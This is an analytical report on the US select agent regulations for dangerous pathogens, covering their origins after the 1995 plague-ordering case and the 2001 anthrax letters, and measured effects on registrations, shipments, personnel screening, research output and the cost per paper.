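# Measured Effects of Dangerous-Pathogen Research Rules on Safety and Scientific Output

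## The rules after 2001 and why their effects are hard to measure

In the United States, an institution must register with the federal government to keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or any of several dozen other pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals, plants or their products. The government calls these materials select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program, a joint office of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, registers the institutions, inspects them and collects their accident reports. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will handle the agents. Most of this system dates from 2002 and 2003 and was a response to the anthrax letters of October 2001. The rules are meant to prevent misuse and accidents while still allowing research on vaccines and treatments that depends on the same organisms. There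 is little direct evidence on whether they succeed. The system's record of more than two decades also matters to people designing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### From a mail-order case to a licensing law

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had trained in microbiology and was associated with the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria, *Yersinia pestis*, from a company that supplies microbes to researchers. No law prevented him from doing so. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the federal committee that dealt with the aftermath, describes the case in *Pathogen Security*. The supplier wanted evidence of an established laboratory, so Harris faxed false information on a fake letterhead and gave his home address. When he phoned to complain about the delay, what he said about his planned experiments alarmed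 the staff, who called CDC. Police eventually found three unopened vials in the glove compartment of his car, and Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

Congress responded in April 1996 with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. From April 1997, any laboratory that shipped or received one of 42 listed agents had to register with CDC and report the transfer. Laboratories that already held an agent and did not transfer it did not have to register. This gap became obvious in 2001, when mailed spores caused 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, and in particular the strain found in the victims. CDC could name only those that had shipped or received it since 1997, and Morse judges that this list was probably incomplete.

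The first of the two laws that followed, the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose and barred "restricted persons" from select agents altogether. These are people with serious criminal convictions or indictments, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people committed to a mental institution by a court, people with a dishonorable discharge, those in the country unlawfully, and most nationals of states that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism. *The Current Regulatory Environment*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, says that by several accounts the drafters took the list from handgun law, reasoning that people unfit to own a handgun should not possess pathogens either.

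The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 extended control from transfers to possession and use, required the FBI checks, and gave the Department of Agriculture parallel powers over animal and plant pathogens, which almost doubled the list. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent, issued the first regulations in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), and they took effect on February 7, 2003. The FBI could not check thousands of scientists at once, so a second interim rule in November 2003 let the government issue provisional certificates while the checks went on (Federal Register, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, 2005). Final rules took effect in the spring of 2005.

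### One laboratory's path through the system

A university group that wants to study plague must follow the federal regulations in *Select Agents and Toxins*, available online in the eCFR and cited here as they stood in August 2026. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) describes how the rules work in practice in its report on 2024.

The university applies for registration on behalf of its scientists. Its form names the agents, people, rooms and work involved. The university also appoints a Responsible Official, who must be physically present at the institution and have every registered room inspected once a year. Approval makes the university a registered entity. Its certificate covers specific agents and activities at one site, which can include many laboratories. The wait for approval varies widely. Of the seven new applications that the program approved in 2024, one had arrived that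 year and another in 2019.

Nobody at the university may work with the bacteria, or have access to them, without first passing a security risk assessment. This is an electronic records check in which the FBI compares fingerprints and personal details with criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. It looks for anything that makes the applicant a restricted person, or for reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or violent organizations or of work for a foreign power. The form asks about illegal drug use, but the National Academies noted that in 2009 nobody tried to verify the answer. An approval lasts three years, down from five in 2009. By September 2009 the program had processed 31,349 applications and refused 192, or 0.6 percent; 58 of those people appealed and 22 won. In 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people. The figures don't show whether refusals are rare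 because the check deters unsuitable people from applying, because few such people exist in microbiology, or because a records check misses them.

The university must also write plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and test each with a drill at least once a year. The security plan is based on a risk assessment of the site, so two institutions with the same bacterium may legally protect it in different ways. Other duties allow less variation. The university must secure its freezers, escort cleaners and repair workers who lack approval, log every entry, and record who took what out of long-term storage and when.

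Inspectors visit before the program issues the certificate and usually again at each renewal, and the law lets them arrive unannounced. They use checklists, examine the building and paperwork, and interview staff. They then send a written report, and the university must reply with proof that it has fixed any faults. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) reported that final reports took an average of 19 business days in 2025. Inspectors do not all interpret the rules the same way. A National Research Council committee found in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) that some security requirements prescribed particular hardware while others set only a goal, and that operators, unsure what the next inspector would accept, often built far more than the risk warranted.

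Once it has its certificate, the group can order its strain, but only from another registered entity or through an approved import, and only after the program has authorized that shipment. The authorization expires after 30 days. The group must confirm receipt within two business days and alert the program if the package is more than 48 hours late. Hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample don't need to register if they report it and then transfer or destroy the material.

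If a vial goes missing or a researcher pricks a finger with a contaminated needle, the university must notify the program immediately and file a theft, loss or release report within seven days. A release includes any escape past the primary barriers of the containment area and any event that exposes a worker, even if nothing leaves the room. A missing vial counts as a loss even if it turns up the next day.

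The certificate lasts at most three years. During that time, the university needs prior approval to add a room, an agent or a new line of work. In 2024 the program approved 960 amendments, 551 of which changed the description of existing work. These amendments may be a scientist's most frequent contact with the system, since changing an experimental plan can require filing a form and waiting for approval.

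Enforcement is mostly mild. An entity with systemic faults can enter a voluntary corrective action plan. The program can also suspend or revoke its registration or refer the case for fines, which in 2009 were up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. Criminal violations can lead to prison. By September 2009 the HHS inspector general had fined 13 organizations a total of just under $2 million, and neither department had referred a violation for criminal prosecution. In 2024 the program suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one entity for investigation.

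### Biosafety levels, and what is law and what is advice

Plague work normally requires a laboratory at biosafety level 3. The levels are defined in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual first published in 1984 by CDC and the National Institutes of Health. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for agents that infect through cuts, swallowing or contact with the eyes and mouth. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, and staff handle open cultures inside ventilated cabinets. Level 4 is for life-threatening agents with no vaccine or treatment, and staff work through sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. Levels 3 and 4 are called high containment.

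Biosafety levels cover only accidents. Security requirements depend on which agents a laboratory holds, so a level 3 laboratory with no select agents has no federal duty under these rules to screen its staff.

The manual is also not law. The 1997 transfer rule incorporated it by reference, but the present regulations say only that an entity "should consider" it when writing a biosafety plan. The binding requirement is that the procedures be sufficient to contain the agent. Federal agencies enforce the manual mainly by making compliance a condition of some grants. A company that studies an unlisted pathogen with its own money may therefore be subject to neither the select agent rules nor a grant condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States takes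 place in the private sector. Reporting requirements also vary by agent and funder, some incidents are never reported outside the institution, and no single repository collects the rest.

### The 2010 order and Tier 1

Until 2012 the regulations treated every select agent alike, however dangerous it was. By 2009 the National Research Council's committee was arguing that a single list of more than 80 entries spread attention thinly and might leave the country less secure. It called for sorting agents into risk groups, with rules to match. Political pressure came from outside the committee. *Regulation of Select Agents and Toxins in the U.S.* (Bane, 2015), a presentation by a CDC official, gives a timeline that runs from a congressional hearing in October 2007 through the FBI's anthrax report of August 2008 to a first executive order in January 2009.

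President Obama signed *Executive Order 13546* (White House, 2010) on July 2, 2010. A White House fact sheet, *Executive Order on Optimizing the Security of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2010), attributed the order to the growth of laboratories and budgets since 2001 and to the FBI's conclusion that the anthrax mailer was probably a government researcher. The order also cited the risk that costly and inconsistent oversight could discourage legitimate research. It directed the two departments to designate as Tier 1 the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence, and to consider shortening the list.

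An expert panel scored all 82 agents and toxins against 20 criteria, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2011). HHS's resulting rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), came out that October and named 11 Tier 1 agents, including Ebola virus, botulinum toxin and the agents that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Department of Agriculture's foot-and-mouth and rinderpest viruses brought the Tier 1 total to 13. HHS also removed or excluded 13 agents and toxins and added three viruses, including the coronavirus that caused the 2002–2003 SARS epidemic.

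The plague group must also meet the Tier 1 requirements. The university itself must assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to assess it afterward, with procedures for staff to report on themselves and each other. It must also enroll them in an occupational health program and brief them every year on insider threats. The laboratory needs an intrusion alarm and three physical barriers between the street and the bacteria. Police or guards must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they arrive. Additional rules for smallpox require a perimeter fence, an armed-response capability on site and Top Secret clearances for anyone with unescorted access.

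When HHS summarized the rule, it described the benefit as "a reduced likelihood of the accidental or intentional release" of an agent. It did not estimate the benefit numerically, so nobody could later check the result against a forecast. It also said that information on costs at individual sites was not readily available.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

In 2009 a National Research Council committee wrote of the rules that "if the policies are successful, nothing bad will happen." But a decade in which nothing bad happens is equally consistent with a program that stopped terrorists, a threat that officials had exaggerated, or rules that guarded against the wrong thing. The committee found that the government had collected relatively little data on the program as a whole and could not say with any certainty what its parts cost. The committee did not want policy to rest on "dueling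 anecdotes." Four features of the rules make better evidence hard to get.

After 2001 Congress tightened the rules while also paying for a great expansion of biodefense research, and the two have opposing effects. New funding brings more laboratories, researchers and papers, and more people handling pathogens means more accidents. The rules may drive some researchers away and make the rest more careful. Comparing counts from before and after 2003 shows only the combined effect. Even if publications on anthrax rose, the rules may have prevented many others, and even if accidents rose, each hour of work may have become safer. The effects of later changes are also hard to isolate. The 2010 order followed a scandal and a boom, so a calmer period might have come anyway.

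The reporting duty also created the data that people now use to judge it. Before 2003 the government did not have a full list of who held select agents, let alone a count of their mishaps, so there is no earlier series to compare. Even within the later series, the number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = amount of work × accidents per unit of work × share of accidents reported

The rules affect the accident rate, the share of accidents that staff report, and the amount of work done. Suppose training cuts the accident rate by a third while inspections raise the share reported from 40 to 80 percent. With the same amount of work, reports would rise by a third, and a reader of the totals would conclude that safety had got worse. The amount of work is the denominator needed to turn a count into a rate, and counts of approved people or registered institutions are poor substitutes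 for it. A count of approved people, for example, treats someone who enters the laboratory twice a year the same as someone who works there daily.

Researchers also lack a control group, because the law bound every holder of a listed agent in the country on the same timetable. The laboratories it didn't cover work on pathogens that regulators consider less dangerous, only diagnose patients, or gave up their select agents when the rules arrived. Any of these differences could account for a gap in output or accidents. The rules also varied in practice, since each institution drew up its own security plan and dealt with its own inspectors.

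Finally, the outcomes that matter most are rare. The program reports that since 2003 work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness in the general public. This is weak evidence that the rules work. If one worker would have died every ten years on average without any rules, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of 22 years without a death. That record is also compatible with a true rate as high as about one death every seven years. The evidence on theft is weaker still, because a person can take an invisible trace from a vial and culture it without changing the number of vials in the freezer. The National Research Council's committee therefore said that vial counts give a false sense of security and wanted institutions to track who had access instead.

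A good comparison would need a baseline from before the rules. The committee recommended a baseline survey and a separately funded independent evaluation, but by 2009 the rules had been in force for six years, so any survey would have described a field they had already changed. A comparison would also need the number of hours worked with each agent at each biosafety level. The outcome it measured should not depend on people's willingness to report, which routine blood tests for infection or outside audits could ensure. The outcome should also be common enough to count, such as glove tears or failed equipment checks, with some evidence that these minor failures predict serious ones.

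A study of these effects would also need a comparison group, which revisions of the list could help provide. In 2012 HHS removed the South American type of eastern equine encephalitis virus and the West African clade of monkeypox virus from the list but kept their close relatives on it. Researchers could compare papers, new investigators and costs for the two groups before and after the change. They could also study the SARS coronavirus, which HHS added to the list. Ten commenters had told HHS in 2009 that listing it would drive out expert researchers and so reduce safety, a prediction that could be tested. More recently, the three listed species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, were removed from the list. They were the agents that CDC-led entities registered most often in 2024. All these comparisons would be imperfect because regulators remove agents they consider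 less dangerous, and interest in SARS may have been fading anyway once the virus stopped circulating. Choosing at random which institutions had to comply first would have avoided this problem, though it would have meant a delay for some. In 2012 HHS instead based the deadlines for the newly listed viruses on registration status. Institutions that were already registered had to comply by December 4, 2012, and the others by April 3, 2013.

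## How many laboratories, scientists and shipments the rules cover

At the end of 2024, 230 institutions in the United States were registered to handle select agents, 61 fewer than at the end of 2015. Over the same period, the number of shipments the government approved each year fell by half. These declines do not necessarily mean that the rules drive scientists out of the field. Registrations had been falling since about 2006, at first while universities and federal agencies were adding hundreds of high-containment laboratories.

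### Registered institutions since 2003

The Federal Select Agent Program released its first annual report in June 2016 (CDC, *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*, 2016), thirteen years after the rules took effect. The program had 291 registered entities at the end of 2015 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2016). The table compares that year with 2017 and 2024.

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2024 |
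|---|---|---|---|
| Registered entities at the end of the year | 291 | 263 | 230 |
| of which CDC-led | 251 | 226 | 193 |
| of which led by the Department of Agriculture | 40 | 37 | 37 |
| Entities that withdrew during the year | 27 | 15 | 3 |
| Approved transfers | 463 | 256 | 231 |
| Inspections | 216 | 169 | 196 |
| People refused access | 16 | 17 | 18 |

The Federal Select Agent Program counted 276 entities at the end of 2016. Since then the total has risen only in 2022, by one, and in 2024, by four.

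The best source for the years before 2015 is *Transfer of select agents and toxins* (2015), a study by Shelby, Cartagena and colleagues, CDC staff who worked on the program. It found that between 284 and 336 entities were registered with CDC in each year from 2004 to 2013, and that the number fell by an average of 2.4 percent a year after 2006. A fall at that rate from 336 in 2006 would reach 284 in 2013, so those are probably the figures for those two years. The study left out entities led by the Department of Agriculture. Adding about 40 of those gives roughly 325 for 2013. Taking the total in the 2015 report, adding back its 27 withdrawals and subtracting its two new registrations gives about 316 for the end of 2014, which is consistent with the 2013 estimate.

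A published figure of more than 400 registered facilities in 2012 does not fit the other counts. CDC probably had about 290 of them that year, so the Department of Agriculture would have had to be the lead agency for more than 100, but three years later it led only 40. The larger figure may count something else, such as every facility registered over several years. More than 500 entities registered with CDC at some point between 2003 and 2013, though never more than 336 at once after 2003.

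That total of 500 also implies that at least 160 institutions joined after the first group, replacing others that left. Some of those that left had probably registered in the initial rush and then found they had no need to. The program recorded 105 withdrawals from 2015 to 2024, at least 57 of them in the first three years. Between the end of 2015 and the end of 2024, 78 entities withdrew but the total dropped by only 61, so only about 17 joined, seven of them in 2024. The decline is therefore due at least as much to a lack of newcomers as to departures.

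### More laboratories, fewer registrations

*High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the fullest record of the growth in laboratories. In 2004, 150 CDC-registered entities ran 415 BSL-3 laboratories. By 2008, 242 entities ran 1,362. The number at universities rose from 120 to 474, and the number at federal agencies rose from 130 to 395. Much of the money came from the biodefense research program, which received about $1 billion a year in new funds after the anthrax letters. State health departments also used preparedness grants to build BSL-3 laboratories, increasing their total from 71 in 2002 to 139 in 2003.

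Some of this growth may reflect how laboratories were recorded. Entities did not have to be fully registered until November 2003, so the jump from 415 laboratories in 2004 to 782 in 2005 may partly reflect late paperwork. Each institution also decided whether a "laboratory" meant one room or a suite. But the count rose by another 74 percent between 2005 and 2008, which is hard to attribute to paperwork.

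From 2006 to 2008 the number of BSL-3 laboratories at CDC-registered entities rose by a quarter, while the number of registered entities fell. Both could happen because an entity can be an entire university with several laboratories. Entities with BSL-3 space had an average of 2.8 such laboratories in 2004 and 5.6 in 2008.

Registration also depends on which pathogens a laboratory holds, so a BSL-3 laboratory that studies only West Nile virus or hantavirus, neither of them a select agent, does not need to register. An institution that destroys its plague cultures, or sends them to another registered entity, can leave the register and keep its BSL-3 rooms open for other work. CDC officials told GAO that some owners also build laboratories to level 3 for future projects but work at level 2 in the meantime. The decline in registrations since 2015 therefore does not show that the country has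 fewer high-containment laboratories, and the number may have grown.

In 2009, nobody knew how many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories there were. GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for tracking all of these laboratories and whether they knew the number, and all 12 answered no to both questions. In a separate 2007 web survey, a number of biosafety officers and similar contacts said their institutions had high-containment laboratories outside the select agent program. GAO had not chosen them at random, so their answers show that such laboratories existed but not how common they were. Intelligence officials wanted a full list because a scientist could carry a small sample from a registered laboratory to an unregistered one and grow it there. CDC officials believed they at least knew of every BSL-4 laboratory, since nobody would pay for one without planning to use select agents.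 GAO countered with the example of a state laboratory in Virginia that could legally open without registering if it used only harmless substitutes and inactivated samples.

The program's annual reports still cover only registered entities, and they count institutions with BSL-3 space rather than individual laboratories. In 2024, 181 registered institutions had BSL-3 space, compared with 279 in GAO's figures for 2008. Eight had BSL-4 space, up from five in 2008.

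The number of laboratories also grew much faster than the number of inspectors. CDC's select agent division had 25 inspectors in 2004 and 28 in 2008, while its budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million. There were 17 registered BSL-3 laboratories per inspector in 2004 and 49 in 2008. GAO found no evaluation of how this affected the quality of oversight. The later fall in registrations has eased the inspectors' workload somewhat, with inspections per entity rising from 0.74 in 2015 to 0.85 in 2024.

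### Why registrations fell

The program asks institutions why they are withdrawing. All three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed to possess or work with select agents. A university could truthfully say this whether it had lost a grant or grown tired of the paperwork, so the answers do little to explain the withdrawals.

Registrations fell from 263 in 2017 to 230 in 2024, even though nothing was removed from the list between those years. The lists printed in the two years' reports differ only by one addition, laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The program can also exempt individual weakened strains, as it did eight times in 2015, and this may have allowed a few institutions to deregister. The removal of the three *Brucella* species on January 16, 2025 is likely to have a much larger effect on the 2025 figures, because an institution that held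 nothing else on the list could then deregister and continue the same experiments. The latest full report, which the Federal Select Agent Program published in September 2025, covers 2024. For 2025, the program has issued a summary of its inspection reports. It completed 164 of these reports that year, when a lapse in federal funding limited its work for 43 days.

The end of the funding surge may have contributed to the decline in registrations later, but it didn't start the decline, which began in the middle of the boom. If shrinking research grants were the main cause, universities would probably have left fastest, but they left slowest. Academic entities fell from about 93 in 2015 to 82 in 2024, or 12 percent, while state and local government entities fell by about 22 percent, companies by 25 percent and federal entities by 29 percent. These estimates come from applying the published percentages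 to the totals.

The number of laboratories per entity doubled between 2004 and 2008, which fits consolidation, the movement of the same work into fewer and larger institutions. There is little evidence of consolidation since then. The average entity had 38 people with access in 2017 and 39 in 2024, so the entities that remained did not absorb the staff of those that left.

The remaining explanation for the exits is the burden of compliance. Shelby and colleagues found that several institutions transferred agents away before the 2005 and 2012 amendments took effect, and suggested that the new security requirements may have influenced decisions about whether to keep them. In 2017 the program investigated a confidential complaint and found it justified, and the institution withdrew. These cases suggest that the rules caused some exits. However, if the extra Tier 1 requirements were pushing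 institutions to leave or to give up their Tier 1 agents, the share holding those agents should have fallen, but it has averaged around 50 percent since 2015 and was 52 percent in 2024. Some institutions may have left or given up Tier 1 agents because of the requirements in 2013 and 2014, before the annual series begins.

Compliance costs probably matter more for institutions thinking of joining than for registered ones. An established laboratory has already paid for its alarms, plans and trained staff, whereas a new one must pay for them before it can start, and some have waited years for approval. The program received two new applications in 2015, none in 2017 and three in 2024. The rules may deter newcomers, but the numbers would also be low if few new institutions wanted to study these agents anyway. Interviews with institutions that considered registering and decided against it could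 help distinguish between these explanations.

### Shipments

Transfers are the only activity for which the program knows both the total number and how many went wrong, because every shipment of a select agent needs advance approval. Shelby and colleagues counted 4,402 transfers that CDC approved between March 2003 and December 2013, using the program's database and checking its entries against the paper forms. One package was lost, and the FBI concluded that the carrier had probably damaged it and thrown it away. Nobody reported a theft or a release in transit.

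This is better evidence of safety than most of the program's records, because a recipient expecting a parcel will notice if it doesn't arrive. After the loss, CDC began in 2010 to require tracking details for each shipment. The study gives no loss rate for the years before 2003, when institutions told CDC about a transfer only after it was complete, so it offers no comparison with earlier practice. Its authors also worked for the regulator whose performance they were describing. CDC referred 21 shipments for possible penalties, most of them because nobody had asked for approval first, and eight led to fines of $15,000 to $450,000.

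The study's transfer counts also provide a rough test of whether tighter rules reduce exchange between laboratories. Approved transfers ranged from 395 to 522 a year between 2004 and 2013. They fell by 17.8 percent from 2006 to 2007 and by 20.4 percent from 2012 to 2013, in each case after an amendment to the regulations. Shelby and colleagues suggested that the second drop may be partly due to the removal of *Coccidioides*, a fungus, from the list in 2012. The removal can explain only a small part of it, because CDC had approved 174 transfers of the fungus in all the years before then, or about 18 a year, and the range above implies that transfers fell by more than 100 in 2013. Institutions may also have rushed shipments through before the new rules took effect, which would exaggerate the fall afterward. Shelby and colleagues did not attempt a statistical test because they had so few years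 of data.

Transfers fell again after 2015. They dropped by 45 percent in two years, from 463 to 256, while the number of registered entities fell by 10 percent. Bird flu may partly explain the drop, because 2015 was an unusual year in which laboratories reported 304 identifications of the highly pathogenic virus to the Department of Agriculture, compared with 16 in 2017. But most of the drop was in transfers approved by CDC, which fell by 160, while those approved by the department fell by 47. The total then leveled off, at 253 in 2018, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and 231 in 2024.

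The fall in shipments cannot all be attributed to lost collaboration. Eight institutions sent 47 percent of all the agents shipped in the earlier period, so changes at a few places could affect the total. Much of the traffic is also commercial, and botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it accounted for over 90 percent of transfers between companies. Many registered institutions hardly ship at all, and about 40 percent of those registered between 2003 and 2013 never received a transfer of an agent on CDC's list. Shelby and colleagues think that some are diagnostic laboratories that register so they can keep a dangerous sample if one turns up. The total for 2024 includes 75 approvals for senders outside the program, mostly imports, and institutions canceled 47 approved shipments before sending them.

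### Who has access and who is refused

The number of people allowed to handle select agents is harder to trace, because sources count different things. CDC had approved 8,335 people at the end of 2004 and 10,365 at the end of 2008. The Department of Agriculture had approved another 4,149 by February 2009, but some people may have been on both lists, so the combined total was between 10,365 and 14,514. These figures include maintenance, security and computer staff. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FSAP Infographic 2017* (2018) lists 9,916 people with active approvals in 2017. There were 8,434 in 2018 and 8,902 in 2024. The number of approved people therefore fell by between 14 and 39 percent from 2008 to 2024.

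At a U.S. House hearing, Representative Morgan Griffith of Virginia said that the Federal Select Agent Program oversaw 276 laboratories and almost 4,000 individuals. The 276 were institutions, not laboratories. The second number appears to count only one year's approvals. The program approved 3,982 people in 2016, when probably more than twice as many had access.

The FBI refused 18 of the people it checked in 2024, or 0.4 percent of its decisions, and it has refused between 10 and 30 a year since 2015. Of the 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious criminal conviction, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one was barred on mental health grounds. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

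The refusal rate for first-time applicants is probably higher. The 4,210 approvals granted in 2024 include renewals, which are due every three years, so about 3,000 of the 8,902 people with access would renew in a typical year. If all 18 refusals were among the remaining 1,200 or so applicants, the rate for first-time applicants would be 1.5 percent. The growing share of renewals also complicates comparisons over time. The refusal rate was 0.6 percent up to 2009 and has since fallen to 0.4 percent, but it would have fallen even if the check deterred no unsuitable people from applying. Everyone was a first-time applicant in the early years, and people who have already passed once are less likely to fail.

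The records show that the check keeps 10 to 30 people a year away from select agents, and that few refusals are overturned on appeal. They don't show whether any of these people would have done harm. None of the reasons given for refusals in 2024 concerned terrorism or work for a foreign power, and legal status or an old conviction is weak evidence of intent. The records also can't measure deterrence, because people who are deterred never apply. A higher refusal rate would not be evidence of deterrence either, since it would mean that more unsuitable people were still applying.

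The check is also poorly suited to the threat that prompted much of the system. If one in 10,000 people with access were planning an attack, there would be about one among today's 8,902, and approving that person would not visibly change the refusal rate. Bruce Ivins, the scientist whom the FBI named as the anthrax mailer, had worked at the Army's laboratory for 28 years and received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian staff in 2003. After 2001, some institutions added programs to monitor the reliability of their own staff, but GAO found in 2009 that nobody had evaluated what those programs cost or whether they worked.

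## Publications, costs and what scientists report

Scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after the select agent rules took effect, but each paper cost much more in research funding. M. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported both findings in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2010. They compared research on the two pathogens before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, and did the same for a bacterium the laws did not cover. Output clearly grew, but it is much less clear how much of the growth in cost the rules caused, and surveys of scientists only partly resolve this.

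### Papers, authors and partners

Dias and colleagues collected the published literature on *Bacillus anthracis*, the anthrax bacterium, and on Ebola virus. They excluded papers that the laws could not have affected, such as review articles. For each year, they counted the papers, their authors and the authors who were new to the subject. They also mapped collaboration as a network, linking two organizations when their scientists wrote a paper together. Such a network can spread or contract around a few central members. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. Anything that changed microbiology in general, such as rising prices, should have affected *Klebsiella* research too.

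The number of papers per year rose markedly after 2002, as did the number of authors. In the team's announcement, CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism...* (2010), Elizabeth Casman, one of the four researchers, said that some predicted harms had not appeared, including a mass exodus of American scientists. More organizations took part than before and they worked together more, although the team had expected research to concentrate in a few "gatekeeper" institutions. The US Army became much more collaborative. The rules may have produced some of these partnerships, because scientists at unregistered universities can work with live anthrax only by joining a registered institution.

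Morse reports that, after allowing for funding, Dias and colleagues found an influx of new scientists into work on the live pathogens, many of whom later left. *Klebsiella* research had neither the influx nor the higher turnover. Morse suggests that some of the people who left were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. Any field that suddenly takes on many students will lose many of them a few years later, whatever its rules, and a count of authors can't distinguish those students from scientists who left because of the paperwork.

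Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. It would be surprising if the rules caused this decline, since they weigh most heavily on people who hold the virulent strains. Visa delays or export controls might explain it better, though Morse notes that the team did not establish whether export licenses were a significant obstacle. Casman took a firmer view in an interview with the magazine The Scientist. According to Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, she said that collaborations between American and foreign authors "were inhibited."

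The team also telephoned researchers to ask whether these results matched their experience. Most said that collaboration and the range of expertise in the field had grown since 2002, and that their research partnerships had survived. But they found working together slower and more tedious, because the rules restricted access to laboratories and shipments of organisms, particularly to and from other countries. Nearly all complained about the paperwork.

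### The price of a paper

Spending on both pathogens grew much faster than output. Dias and colleagues took funding totals from a database of National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants and a RAND Corporation database of federal research spending, and calculated the number of papers published per million dollars. The first two rows of the table give their averages, as reported by Morse and by CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010). The other rows are calculated from those two by division.

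| | Anthrax | Ebola | *Klebsiella* (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per $1 million before 2002 | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Papers per $1 million after 2002 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Cost per paper before 2002 | $59,000 | $71,000 | $38,000 |
| Cost per paper after 2002 | $333,000 | $167,000 | $59,000 |
| Increase in cost | 5.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Increase relative to the control | 3.7-fold | 1.5-fold | |

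The team described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. That range is close to the raw ratios and does not adjust for the control, *Klebsiella*, where the cost per paper also rose about 1.5-fold without any new rules. Dividing by the control's increase leaves increases of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. These figures are rough because the published averages are whole numbers. Rounding alone could put the adjusted anthrax figure anywhere from 2.9 to 4.8 and the Ebola figure anywhere from 1.3 to 1.8. Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive* repeated an incorrect statement that the control's figures had stayed the same.

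Morse gave several reasons not to blame the rules for the whole increase, starting with the kind of research scientists were doing. After 2001 the government wanted vaccines and drugs, and testing them takes animals, including primates, kept in high-containment laboratories. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, explain why this is expensive. The Food and Drug Administration requires evidence from animals whose illness closely resembles the human disease. The studies must also meet a formal quality standard, which takes more staff and documentation, and they compete with basic research for the same rooms. One such study could cost as much as many ordinary experiments and yield a single paper. The control, *Klebsiella* research, can't correct for this because it had no comparable program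 of countermeasures.

Morse also pointed out that universities had been making researchers charge more of their salaries to grants. This objection is weaker, because *Klebsiella* researchers should have faced the same pressure, and dividing by the control removes effects shared by both fields.

A third objection is that Dias and colleagues, as they admitted, could not match funding to particular papers. The early figures look suspiciously low. Before 2002, an anthrax paper cost $59,000, which would barely have paid a scientist for a year, so other money probably supported some of that work. If the databases recorded only half the money spent on anthrax before 2002, the true increase in cost per paper would be 2.8-fold, or 1.9-fold relative to the control.

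The funding boom is a further problem because papers appear years after the money that paid for them. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year and publishes 100 papers a year, each three years after its funding arrived. If funding jumps to $50 million, the field will still publish 100 papers a year for the next three years, so papers per million dollars will fall from 10 to 2 although nobody has become less productive. Some of the new money also went into buildings and equipment, which produce papers slowly if at all. Research on *Klebsiella* had neither the new rules nor the biodefense boom, so a comparison with it cannot separate their effects. Either could also explain why the cost of anthrax papers rose more than that of Ebola papers. Anthrax was a natural target for new money because it was the weapon used in 2001, while people studying Ebola already worked under the strictest containment,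 so the new rules may have changed less for them.

Even allowing for these objections, research on both regulated pathogens became more expensive relative to the control. Scientists' own accounts make it likely that the rules contributed, and give a rough idea of how much. Some of the people Casman interviewed said their work took twice as long because of the paperwork. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) quotes a researcher who spent as much as 20 to 25 percent of his time on administration. Losing a quarter of one's time raises the cost of the remaining work by a third, and taking twice as long doubles it. The adjusted Ebola figure of 1.5 falls between these, but the anthrax figure of 3.7 is far above both. This suggests that the rules made research perhaps between a third more expensive and twice as expensive, and that most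 of the remaining increase for anthrax came from the boom and the shift toward animal testing. The check is rough because it relies on a handful of people, one of whom was describing a later version of the rules.

Researchers have continued to count papers, but without a comparison that would isolate the effect of the rules. In *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications*, Ahmad, Baig and colleagues (2022) found 1,090 articles on anthrax vaccines published worldwide from 1991 to 2021. The three most productive years, 2006 to 2008, produced 221 of them, about twice what an even spread would give. On this evidence, anthrax vaccine research was busiest three to five years after the rules took effect, although the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman had warned that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures.

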